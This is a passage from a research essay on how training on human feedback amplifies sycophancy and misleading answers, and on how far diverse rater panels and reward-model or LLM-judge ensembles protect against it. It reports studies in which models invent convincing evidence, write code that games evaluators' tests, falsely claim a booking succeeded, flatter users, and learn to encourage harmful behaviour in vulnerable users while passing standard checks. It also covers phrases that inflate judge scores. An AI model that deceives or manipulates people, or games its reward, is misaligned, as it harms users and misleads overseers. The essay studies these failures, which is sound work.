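| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Much of this preference is harmless, because it was often strongest where the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, people favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 in Community Alignment. The collections differ in raters, questions and instructions, so it is unclear which caused the difference.

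A preference of 59% sounds mild, but training can turn it into a strong habit. Let p be the share of comparisons in which raters choose an answer with some trick over an equally good answer without it. A standard reward model converts p into a reward advantage of ln(p/(1 − p)). Training usually balances the reward against a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the original model. Under the ideal solution to that problem, training multiplies the odds that an answer contains the trick by

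(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly works out conditions under which a bias in preference data biases the reward and then changes behavior. The table below assumes that β is 0.1 and that 20% of answers contained the trick before training.

| How raters respond to the trick | Overall share choosing it | Answers with the trick after training |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses it 59% of the time | 59% | 90% |
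| One rater in ten always chooses it, and the rest are indifferent | 55% | 65% |
| Half choose it 70% of the time, and half choose it 30% of the time | 50% | 20% |

In the last row, opposite reactions cancel out, as described in the first section. But the middle row shows that a trick can work on average without working on most people. It can spread even if it fools only a tenth of the raters, as long as the others are indifferent to it. If the others chose it only 44% of the time, its advantage would disappear. A misleading habit in a trained model therefore doesn't prove that the exploit is universal.

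Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed a small bias grow in this way, using AI judges instead of human raters. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor agreement. For each value, they trained one copy of a small model on scores from a judge told to prize it, and another on scores from a judge told to prize its opposite. They then counted how often each copy endorsed a claim it should have challenged. The average gap between the copies grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000.

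Besides rewarding agreement too much, people approve flawed answers if they are assertive or long, according to earlier studies cited in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In one of those studies, a model trained on votes from a question-and-answer website wrote longer and worse answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on feedback raised the share of answers with a top rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, the training also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). A model can do any of these things without information about the reader.

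### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human approval makes a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are correct. They used two tasks with known solutions. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people who judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, the researchers first watched their evaluators check code. The evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, so in training they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

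Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs, counting only problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

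| Training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | After | Evaluators whose own error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Two simple tests (programming) | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, picked quotations that seemed to support its answer, and stopped contradicting itself. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed harder ones.

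The last column roughly shows how widely the tricks worked. If each answer went to one reader, each reader saw only about seven answers from each version, so chance would hide the effect in many people. Even if training raised every reader's true error rate by 16 points, the average rise with the first reward, only about two thirds of them would show a rise. The 71% is therefore compatible with everyone being misled, but some people may have been immune.

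The two question-answering results are also evidence of transfer between people, because the evaluators were not the people whose judgments trained the reward models. The programming result is weaker evidence of this, because the researchers modeled the reward on the habits of the people who later judged the programs.

These tricks should transfer between evaluators because they exploit a shortage of time and information, and every evaluator had the same few minutes. Williams and colleagues similarly distinguish limits that affect all users equally, such as not seeing what a program does in the background, from weaknesses that only some users have. In one of their simulations, a booking tool always failed, and the model learned to tell users that it had made the reservation. When the researchers filtered such lies out of the training data, the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

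However, a re-examination casts doubt on how Wen and colleagues produced their misleading models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll, who also helped lead the study by Williams and colleagues, is not a general skeptic about manipulation.

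The criticism undermines the claim that ordinary training on human feedback would have produced these models. But whatever went wrong in training, people did accept more of the models' wrong answers, and the models had no information about those people. The experiment is therefore still some evidence that untailored misleading arguments can transfer from one group of people to another, though it is poor evidence of how often standard training produces such arguments.

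### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On the night of Sunday, April 27, the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

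OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had combined badly, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which reproduces the company's first statement, attributes the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

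Before the release, a small number of users tried the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery, and the company released the model because of the positive results from users.

The case suggests that flattery learned from some users' feedback also appeals to the users who try the model next. But OpenAI did not publish how approval varied between people, so flattery might have pleased nearly everyone a little or a minority a great deal. There is also no estimate of how much the thumbs data contributed compared with the other changes. OpenAI says users' stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, but that it had no evidence that memory broadly increased it.

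### Finding a vulnerable minority

Williams and colleagues used simulated users to study what happens when only some users reward bad behavior. In their main experiment on this question, one copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, played a therapist, and another copy played the users. The users described problems such as gambling, smoking or violent anger, and rated the therapist's replies from 1 to 10.

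The researchers created "gameable" users, who approved when the therapist encouraged their harmful wishes, and other users, who approved of sound advice. In each round, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. It scored about the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as before training.

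The model could tell the users apart because each conversation began with a profile, labeled as the AI's memory of the user. The profiles of gameable users described them as gullible or overly dependent on the therapist, while the other profiles described independent people. In follow-up experiments, half of the users were gameable and the researchers changed the clues:

- With no profile, but with a fairly revealing first message, the model learned to manipulate gameable users faster than with the profile.
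- With first messages that gave little away, it struggled after one exchange but had no trouble after two.
- With identical first messages, it had to rely on how the user replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.
- With profiles that differed only in the user's favorite color, it learned that users who liked red were gameable and users who liked blue were not.

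The last result shows that the model could use any recorded detail that correlated with the feedback to identify vulnerable people, without needing to understand why they were vulnerable.

How well the clues work becomes critical when vulnerable users are rare. Let q be the share of gameable users, g the approval that manipulation gains from each of them, and l the approval it loses from each of the others. If the model manipulates a share t of the gameable users and a share f of the others, manipulation raises average approval when

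q · t · g > (1 − q) · f · l

The rates from the identical first messages give t = 0.75 and f = 0.20. When half of the users are gameable, manipulation yields a net gain if g exceeds about a quarter of l. When 2% are gameable, g would have to be about 13 times l, and training would probably push the model to be more selective or to stop. The result with 2% thus depended on profiles that nearly revealed which users were gameable. Williams and colleagues also expect the error rates to change with the proportion of vulnerable users.

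The experiment shows that a model can learn in training to detect and use a difference between users if something reveals that difference. It can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to gamble, because the researchers wrote that tendency into the simulated users. It may also be easier for a model to exploit a copy of itself than a person. Williams and colleagues concede that the feedback is unrealistic for most users, but their argument only requires it to be realistic for a small minority, which they consider plausible.

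This kind of targeting is also less personal than it looks. The model learned two ways of behaving and a rule for choosing between them. It applied the rule to new users, so it was exploiting a type of person, as a campaign does when it sends different ads to each party's voters.

### Agreement as a single rule

Flattery complicates the distinction between universal and personalized exploits. Suppose Ana believes rent control lowers rents and Ben believes it raises them. A chatbot that agrees with everybody will tell both of them they are right. Like the adversary in the reward game, it applies the same rule to both people but produces different outputs, and Ben would probably reject the reply written for Ana.

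Flattery would look like a personalized exploit if compared with the best single message, but like a universal one if compared with the best single instruction, such as "agree with the user".

The single rule also explains how training on pooled feedback can produce flattery. A fixed opinion about rent control pleases some users and annoys others, so its effects on the reward partly cancel out. Agreeing with the user pleases both Ana and Ben, so its effects don't cancel out if the raters are the users themselves or judge as if they were. Chatbot Arena users rate replies to their own messages, and the workers behind HH-RLHF had instructions to choose as if they had written the requests.

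Models appear to follow such a rule. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites a study in which models endorsed either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective they received. In a political simulation by Williams and colleagues, the model inferred each user's leaning from the wording of a question, without needing a profile, and learned to agree more strongly with users across the political spectrum.

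Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how adding a user profile affects inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses or fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular invented person, and sent them to 14 models. In some conditions, a one-paragraph profile or a long earlier conversation came before the message.

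| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Profile of the person who "wrote" the message | +7.0 points |
| That profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.5 |
| That profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 |
| Long personal conversation without a profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Profile of a different person | little change |
| Long technical conversation without a profile | −1.5 |

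The difference between the two profiles is the clearest sign that models tailor their agreement to the individual. Both profiles described a person, but only the one that fit the message made models much more agreeable. This matched profile made all 14 models more agreeable, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. However, part of the increase was not specific to the individual. Personal conversations without a profile made models more agreeable even when they came from somebody else.

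These results describe what models write, not whether it misleads anyone. The people were synthetic, and an AI grader judged the replies, although it agreed with human judgments on about 92% of the examples used to check it. The researchers also did not train the 14 models, so the results can't show whether human feedback taught the models to use profiles this way.

### Testing on people outside the training

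To find out which kind of exploit a model has learned, researchers would have to test its outputs on people whose feedback was not used in training. They would need questions with known answers, so that they could count errors rather than measure approval. They would also need to vary what the model knows about these people and show some of them replies written for someone else. The table shows the pattern to expect from each kind of exploit.

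| What the model learned | New person, nothing known about them | New person, profile or conversation available | New person reads a reply written for someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared trick, such as invented evidence | Misleads | Misleads about equally | Misleads |
| A shared rule with individual outputs, such as agreement | Misleads little | Misleads | Misleads mainly if the two people are alike |
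| Quirks of the individual raters | Misleads little | Misleads little until the model has learned about this person | Misleads little |

None of the studies above fills in a whole row. The question-answering experiments by Wen and colleagues come closest to filling the first column, though the doubts about their training still apply. The reward models in the British persuasion experiments chose replies that worked on new people, but the models always had the conversation as input, so the experiments don't distinguish a shared trick from a shared rule.

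Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, also tested a trained model on new people. In their study, 835 Americans gave their views on ten political issues before and after reading texts about them. One group read neutral texts, another read texts by GPT-4, and the other three read texts by a small model at successive stages of its training. The researchers trained this model first on conspiracy websites, which made it willing to write persuasively on request, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had shifted a reader's opinion more than the other.

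Training on the arguments made the model more persuasive than training on conspiracy texts alone (d = 0.30). Learning which argument in a pair had worked better added almost nothing (d = 0.03). A model would gain little from that information if each argument worked only on particular readers, so the result might seem to suggest that persuasion depends on readers' personal quirks.

But the pairs may have been too noisy. The researchers picked them by the change in a reader's rating, and if each change came from one reader, the "better" argument may just have had the more persuadable reader. A model would learn little from such pairs even if some arguments were stronger for everybody. The last stage of training may also have been too light to matter. Both models also tailored every text to its reader's profile. The only untailored texts were the neutral ones, so the experiment can't compare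 tailored arguments with untailored ones.

A complete test could reuse Wen and colleagues' question-answering design once the training is corrected. Half of the new evaluators would see arguments written without information about them, and the other half would see arguments the same model wrote after reading their profiles. If both groups accepted equally many wrong answers, the profiles would have added nothing. If only the second group accepted more wrong answers than evaluators did before training, swapping the arguments between evaluators would show whether the model had tailored them to individuals or just wrote better arguments when it had more information.

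## How far a diverse panel of raters protects

If training makes a model produce whatever its raters approve of, one defense is to choose raters who differ, hoping that a trick that fools one will fail on another. How much this helps depends on how often the raters make the same mistakes and on how the model changes when it is trained on the new panel's ratings.

### Majority votes by independent raters

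Nine people judge an answer that contains a trick, and the answer passes if at least five approve of it. If the trick fools each person independently with probability 0.3, it passes with probability

Σ C(9, k) · 0.3ᵏ · 0.7⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to k = 9, which is about 0.10

Suppose a panel of nine raters decides by majority vote, and a trick fools each rater independently with probability 0.3. The panel lets the trick through about 10% of the time, compared with 30% for a single rater. If the trick fools each rater with probability 0.7, the panel lets it through about 90% of the time and does worse than a single rater. With 25 raters, the two figures are about 2% and 98%. If raters always err together, so that a trick fools either all of them or none, the panel does no better than one rater in either case.

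The French mathematician Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that voters decide independently and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. By the same reasoning, if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

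A universal exploit misleads most people in a population, so a large panel of independent raters from that population will approve it almost every time. Majority voting protects against exploits that mislead only a minority, but adding raters makes the panel more likely to approve those that mislead a majority.

### Raters who err together

Let r be the average correlation between two raters' errors. The share of n raters who are wrong then varies from one output to the next as much as it would with a smaller number of independent raters:

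effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

With r at 0.3, nine raters count as about 2.6. A hundred count as 3.26, and no panel can exceed 1/r, or 3.3.

Raters who work separately can still make correlated errors. The encyclopedia entry notes that even secret votes are correlated if they have common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts or a noisy room. For raters of a language model, the most important common cause is the text they all read, which training has shaped to win their approval. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters' working conditions could bias many of their labels in the same direction. It offers a method for auditing this bias but does not estimate its size.

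The effective number of raters does not determine how often a majority will be wrong. Each column of the table below describes an invented stream of outputs. In the first, four outputs in seven fool each rater with probability 0.45, and the others with probability 0.10. In the second, one output in 13 is close to a universal exploit and fools each rater with probability 0.90, and the others with probability 0.25. Both streams fool 30% of raters on average, and both give r = 1/7, so nine raters count as 4.2 in either stream.

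| Raters on the panel | Majority wrong, many fairly persuasive outputs | Majority wrong, a few near-universal exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 22% | 12% |
| 101 | 9% | 8% |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% | 8% |

Correlation that only adds noise means a panel needs more raters to reach the right answer, but no number of raters is enough in cases where something they share makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result. If S is everything the voters have in common in a given case, and p(S) is each voter's chance of being right in that case, then the majority's error rate approaches the probability that p(S) is below one half as the number of voters grows.

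### How training responds to the panel

Jury theorems take the cases as given, whereas training searches for outputs that win approval. The most realistic version in the encyclopedia assumes that easy cases are at least as common as misleading ones. For example, a voter's chance of being right must be 0.6 at least as often as it is 0.4, and the same must hold for every other pair of chances equally far above and below 0.5. That may be reasonable for a court, but an exploit that appeared in one answer out of 13 before training may appear in most answers afterwards. A correlation between raters' errors measured on ordinary outputs can therefore greatly underestimate the correlation on the outputs that training produces.

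An example with two equally large groups of people, A and B, and three exploits shows what a varied panel changes. Exploit X fools 80% of group A and 20% of group B, Y does the reverse, and Z fools 60% of both.

| | Raters from A only | Mixed panel, raters hidden | Mixed panel, raters recognizable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit that earns most approval | X | Z | X for A, Y for B |
| Raters it fools | 80% | 60% | 80% |
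| People fooled in the whole population | 50% | 60% | 80% |

On the hidden mixed panel, X and Y each fool half the raters and do worse than Z. Training therefore finds an exploit that works on everybody instead of one that suits a single group. The last row assumes that the finished model can tell users apart only if it could tell raters apart during training. Mixing the raters protects group A somewhat, but it triples the share of group B that the model misleads and raises the overall share.

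The value of a mixed panel depends on how much approval the honest answer wins. If an honest answer would win approval from 70% of each group, X beats it when all the raters come from A, but no exploit beats it on the hidden mixed panel, so training would favor honesty. If the honest answer wins only 55%, because it is dull or unwelcome, Z beats it even on the mixed panel, and the panel fails to protect against the exploit.

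The protection fails if the model can guess each rater's group well enough. A model that guesses correctly with probability a, and picks X or Y accordingly, fools 0.2 + 0.6a of the raters. That exceeds Z's 60% once a passes two thirds, and an honest answer's 70% once a passes five sixths. A developer therefore needs to keep the model's guesses fairly poor, but doesn't need perfect secrecy. Removing profiles may not be enough, since in Williams and colleagues' simulations the model could identify susceptible users from their replies alone. Raters who write their own questions reveal a good deal about themselves, and would reveal less if they judged answers to questions someone else wrote.

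### How often people make the same mistakes

The protection also depends on how similar people's errors are. In *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, Keck and Tang (2020) asked 152 people to estimate the dates of 40 historical events. One group had seven seconds per question and instructions to follow their intuition. Another had unlimited time and instructions to reason carefully, and a third had unlimited time and no instructions on how to think. Keck and Tang then averaged the answers of randomly assembled crowds.

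| Crowd | Average error of one person | Average error of 48 people | Correlation between two people's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reasoning | 190 years | 88 years | 0.18 |
| Intuition | 203 | 82 | 0.07 |
| No instructions | 186 | 79 | 0.16 |
| Half reasoning, half intuition | 197 | 52 | −0.03 between the halves |

The people in the mixed crowd were no better individually, so the improvement came from their errors cancelling out. If everyone's errors vary about equally, then by the formula 48 careful reasoners are equivalent to roughly 5 independent people, and the mixed crowd to roughly 15. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which 98 people forecast soccer matches.

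A developer could easily copy this by asking some raters for a first impression and others for a slow check. But historical dates are not designed to mislead anyone. A fluent invented reference may well seem right at first glance and also survive careful reading by someone who cannot look it up, in which case both kinds of rater would make the same mistake.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared the errors of ten people and several image classifiers on harder material: 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. It measured overlap in errors with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two observers err together only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always err together. Kappa averaged 0.33 between people. It was 0.71 between two networks with quite different designs, but only about 0.07 between either network and people. Kappa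 equals the correlation if both observers err equally often, so nine such people would count as about 2.5 independent raters and nine such networks as about 1.3. Geirhos and colleagues remark that the consistency between networks probably makes ensembles of them less useful than one would hope.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives a third estimate. Its questions were about whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another, or about which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. A hundred people had labeled each question. Ten human labels counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16.

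Kohli defined the correct answer as the one most of the hundred people gave. The majority can therefore never be wrong, and if a sentence misled 80 of the 100, the other 20 would be counted as wrong. The calculation also drew labels at random from the totals for each item, which leaves out any tendency of particular groups to make the same mistakes. The estimate is useless for detecting a universal exploit, though it describes ordinary disagreement well enough.

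Taken at face value, a correlation of 0.07 would limit a panel of any size to the equivalent of 14 independent raters, and a correlation of 0.33 would limit it to 3. But none of these studies used outputs optimized to deceive. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments did judge such outputs, and most made more errors after the model was trained, which is consistent with a high correlation.

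### Ensembles of reward models

Panels are easier to test against an optimizer when their members are machines. The closest counterpart to a panel of raters is an ensemble of reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) trained several reward models on the same preference data and combined their scores. They compared two kinds of ensemble. In one, the members shared their initial training on general text and differed only in the random settings of the later training on preferences. In the other, the random settings differed from the start of the initial training.

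Ensembles of reward models did better than a single reward model, and ensembles whose members differed from the start did better than those whose members diverged late. Even these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting errors in the reward. Some exploits still worked because every reward model in the ensemble made similar errors.

Averaging cannot remove such errors, and neither can attention to disagreement. Write judge i's score for an answer as

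score = true quality + c + eᵢ

where c is the error that all the judges share and eᵢ is the error peculiar to judge i. Averaging many judges shrinks the second error and leaves c untouched. The spread between the judges' scores depends only on the eᵢ. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point in a more general form, and concludes that disagreement reveals errors specific to individual judges but is blind to an error they all share. A developer who penalizes answers on which judges disagree therefore discourages exploits like X and Y while leaving the reward for an exploit like Z intact.

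*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment that produced something like Z. A model learned to solve school mathematics problems from evaluators' opinions of its solutions rather than from an answer key. With a single evaluator, accuracy rose and then collapsed while the reward kept climbing. Using several different models as evaluators made the reward smoother, but the same collapse occurred late in training. The model had apparently found strategies that worked across evaluators.

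Image classifiers provide further evidence that exploits developed against varied targets work more broadly. Huang and colleagues' perturbations worked much better on unfamiliar encoders when they were developed on many encoders rather than one. Elsayed and colleagues' perturbations would have passed a rule requiring all ten of their networks to agree, and some also swayed people. An attacker who trains against a diverse panel may find exploits that are more dangerous to people outside it.

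### Panels of machine judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, and often combine models from several companies in the hope that their errors will differ. Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families. On the main set of 1,000 items, the correlation between their errors averaged 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. The majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of gaps like this between actual and independent judges, except for one method that helped on some data and hurt on other data.

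Using judges from different model families gave little protection. Judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different ones, and keeping just the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of independent judges to 1.9. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and instructions to check product labels for online shops, found a wider gap, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Even so, the 21 combinations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges.

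A more independent panel can also be less accurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three of the strongest current models, from three companies, on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adding weaker models increased the effective number of judges without improving the result. A mixed bank of 11 judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time, while the three strong models were equivalent to 1.4 and were right 93.3% of the time. The mixed bank did better, by 71% to 68%, on a set of safety questions that were much harder for the strong models. Diversity seems to help more where even the best judges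 are often wrong.

Machine judges can have exploits in common, as well as ordinary errors. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found short phrases that raised the scores one small model gave to texts. The same phrases also raised the scores given by larger models. Judges that compared two texts were harder to fool than judges that scored one text at a time.

### Ways of combining judgments

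A developer also has to decide how to combine a panel's judgments into a reward or a verdict. Training a reward model on pooled choices roughly averages them. The alternatives require several judgments of the same output, or a record of who made each judgment.

The next table shows the results of applying four rules to ten raters, five from each group in the earlier example. Raters within each group decide independently. Both groups like one of the good answers. Another is accurate but unwelcome to group B, so 90% of A but only 50% of B approve of it. Every figure except the average is the probability that the output passes.

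| Output | Average approval | Majority (6 of 10) | Majority in each group (3 of 5) | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer both groups like | 90% | 99.8% | 98% | 35% |
| Good answer unwelcome to B | 70% | 88% | 50% | 2% |
| Z, which fools 60% of both groups | 60% | 63% | 47% | 0.6% |
| X, which fools 80% of A and 20% of B | 50% | 34% | 5% | 0.01% |

Requiring unanimity stops nearly every exploit here, but it also rejects 65% of the answers both groups like and 98% of the unwelcome truths. Requiring a majority in each group defends well against X and rejects almost none of the answers both groups like, but it still rejects half of the unwelcome truths.

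In training, how outputs rank matters more than how often each one passes. Averaging approval across groups ranks the unwelcome truth (70%) above Z (60%). A worst-group rule, which scores each output by its approval in the group that likes it least, gives the truth 50% and Z 60%, so it would train the model to replace an accurate statement that offends one group with a falsehood that persuades both. This rule makes sense if group-specific exploits are the main danger, but it can do harm if universal ones are.

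Kohli's data allow a rough estimate of how many errors a unanimity rule would prevent and how many correct verdicts it would discard. The nine machine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 290 of them. Accepting only unanimous verdicts would have reduced the errors from 280 under majority vote to 29, but it would also have discarded about 430 items that the majority had judged correctly. The 29 errors, which all nine judges made, are 9% of the unanimous verdicts, where independence would predict about 0.02%. Unanimity is therefore much weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it would be if the judges erred independently.

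Hossain and colleagues also compared rules for deciding which of a panel's verdicts to trust. For errors that most judges share, they gave less weight to agreement between closely correlated judges. For errors concentrated in a vulnerable subgroup, they ranked each verdict by how many judges outside the subgroup supported it. No single rule they tried worked best in both situations. The average correlation between judges was also a poor guide, since it could fall while errors in a subgroup made the majority less reliable. They recommend using a small set of examples with known answers to help choose a rule. On eight collections of factual claims, this procedure selected a plain majority vote every time.

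Another option is to combine judges that have little in common. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person and a machine judge a case separately, and their verdict stands if they agree. Suppose a trick fools each with probability 0.3, independently, and a second person settles any disagreement. The trick then passes 21.6% of the time, the same as with a majority of three people, but the procedure needs only 1.42 human judgments per case on average. Such pairs are attractive because Geirhos and colleagues found near-zero overlap between people's and networks' errors. The overlap would probably grow if a model trained against both, since Gaziv and colleagues' pictures show that networks and people share weaknesses that a search can find.

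### Disagreement about values

All of these calculations assume that an output is either good or bad and that raters who approve of a bad one are mistaken. Critics can object that much disagreement is not error. Two people may both understand a joke about religion and still differ over whether a chatbot should tell it. Some collections of ratings, including DICES and PRISM, record who the raters are, so researchers can see where groups disagree. But researchers can't tell from the disagreement alone which group, if either, has been fooled. If the groups disagree because their values differ, a rule that overrules the minority ignores the judgments of people who have made no mistake.

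The encyclopedia entry acknowledges that jury theorems require a correct answer that exists before the vote, and that judgments of taste may have none. It adds that in politics the problem is often an ambiguous question. Voters choosing a president, for example, may be judging who would serve the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. "Which answer is better?" is ambiguous in the same way, since one rater may take it to mean more accurate and another more pleasant. Asking separately whether a claim is true and whether the rater likes the answer would turn some apparent conflicts of values into questions with a known answer, and leave the real conflicts visible.

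Some disagreement among raters comes from mistakes or unsettled opinions rather than from values or exploits. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which covers offensive online comments, lists misclicks and carelessness among the causes of disagreement and notes that the same person may judge a borderline comment differently the second time. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that raters often answer without having a settled opinion. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, so the inconsistency did not cancel out.

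Consistent judgments don't prove that a rater is expressing a value, though, because a loyal partisan may accept the same false claim every time. A better test is to give raters the missing evidence, such as the text of a source that an answer misquotes, and ask them again. Disagreement that disappears was probably about facts, and any that remains is more likely to reflect different values.

Averaging ratings is defensible when raters disagree about values, because it gives every rater's preference some weight. It can be the wrong choice when they disagree because some missed a factual error. If eight raters liked an answer but the ninth discovered that its main reference does not exist, the answer should fail. A panel can only benefit from such a discovery if raters can give reasons and someone checks them. If a reward model is trained on approvals alone, the discovery counts only as one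 vote against eight.
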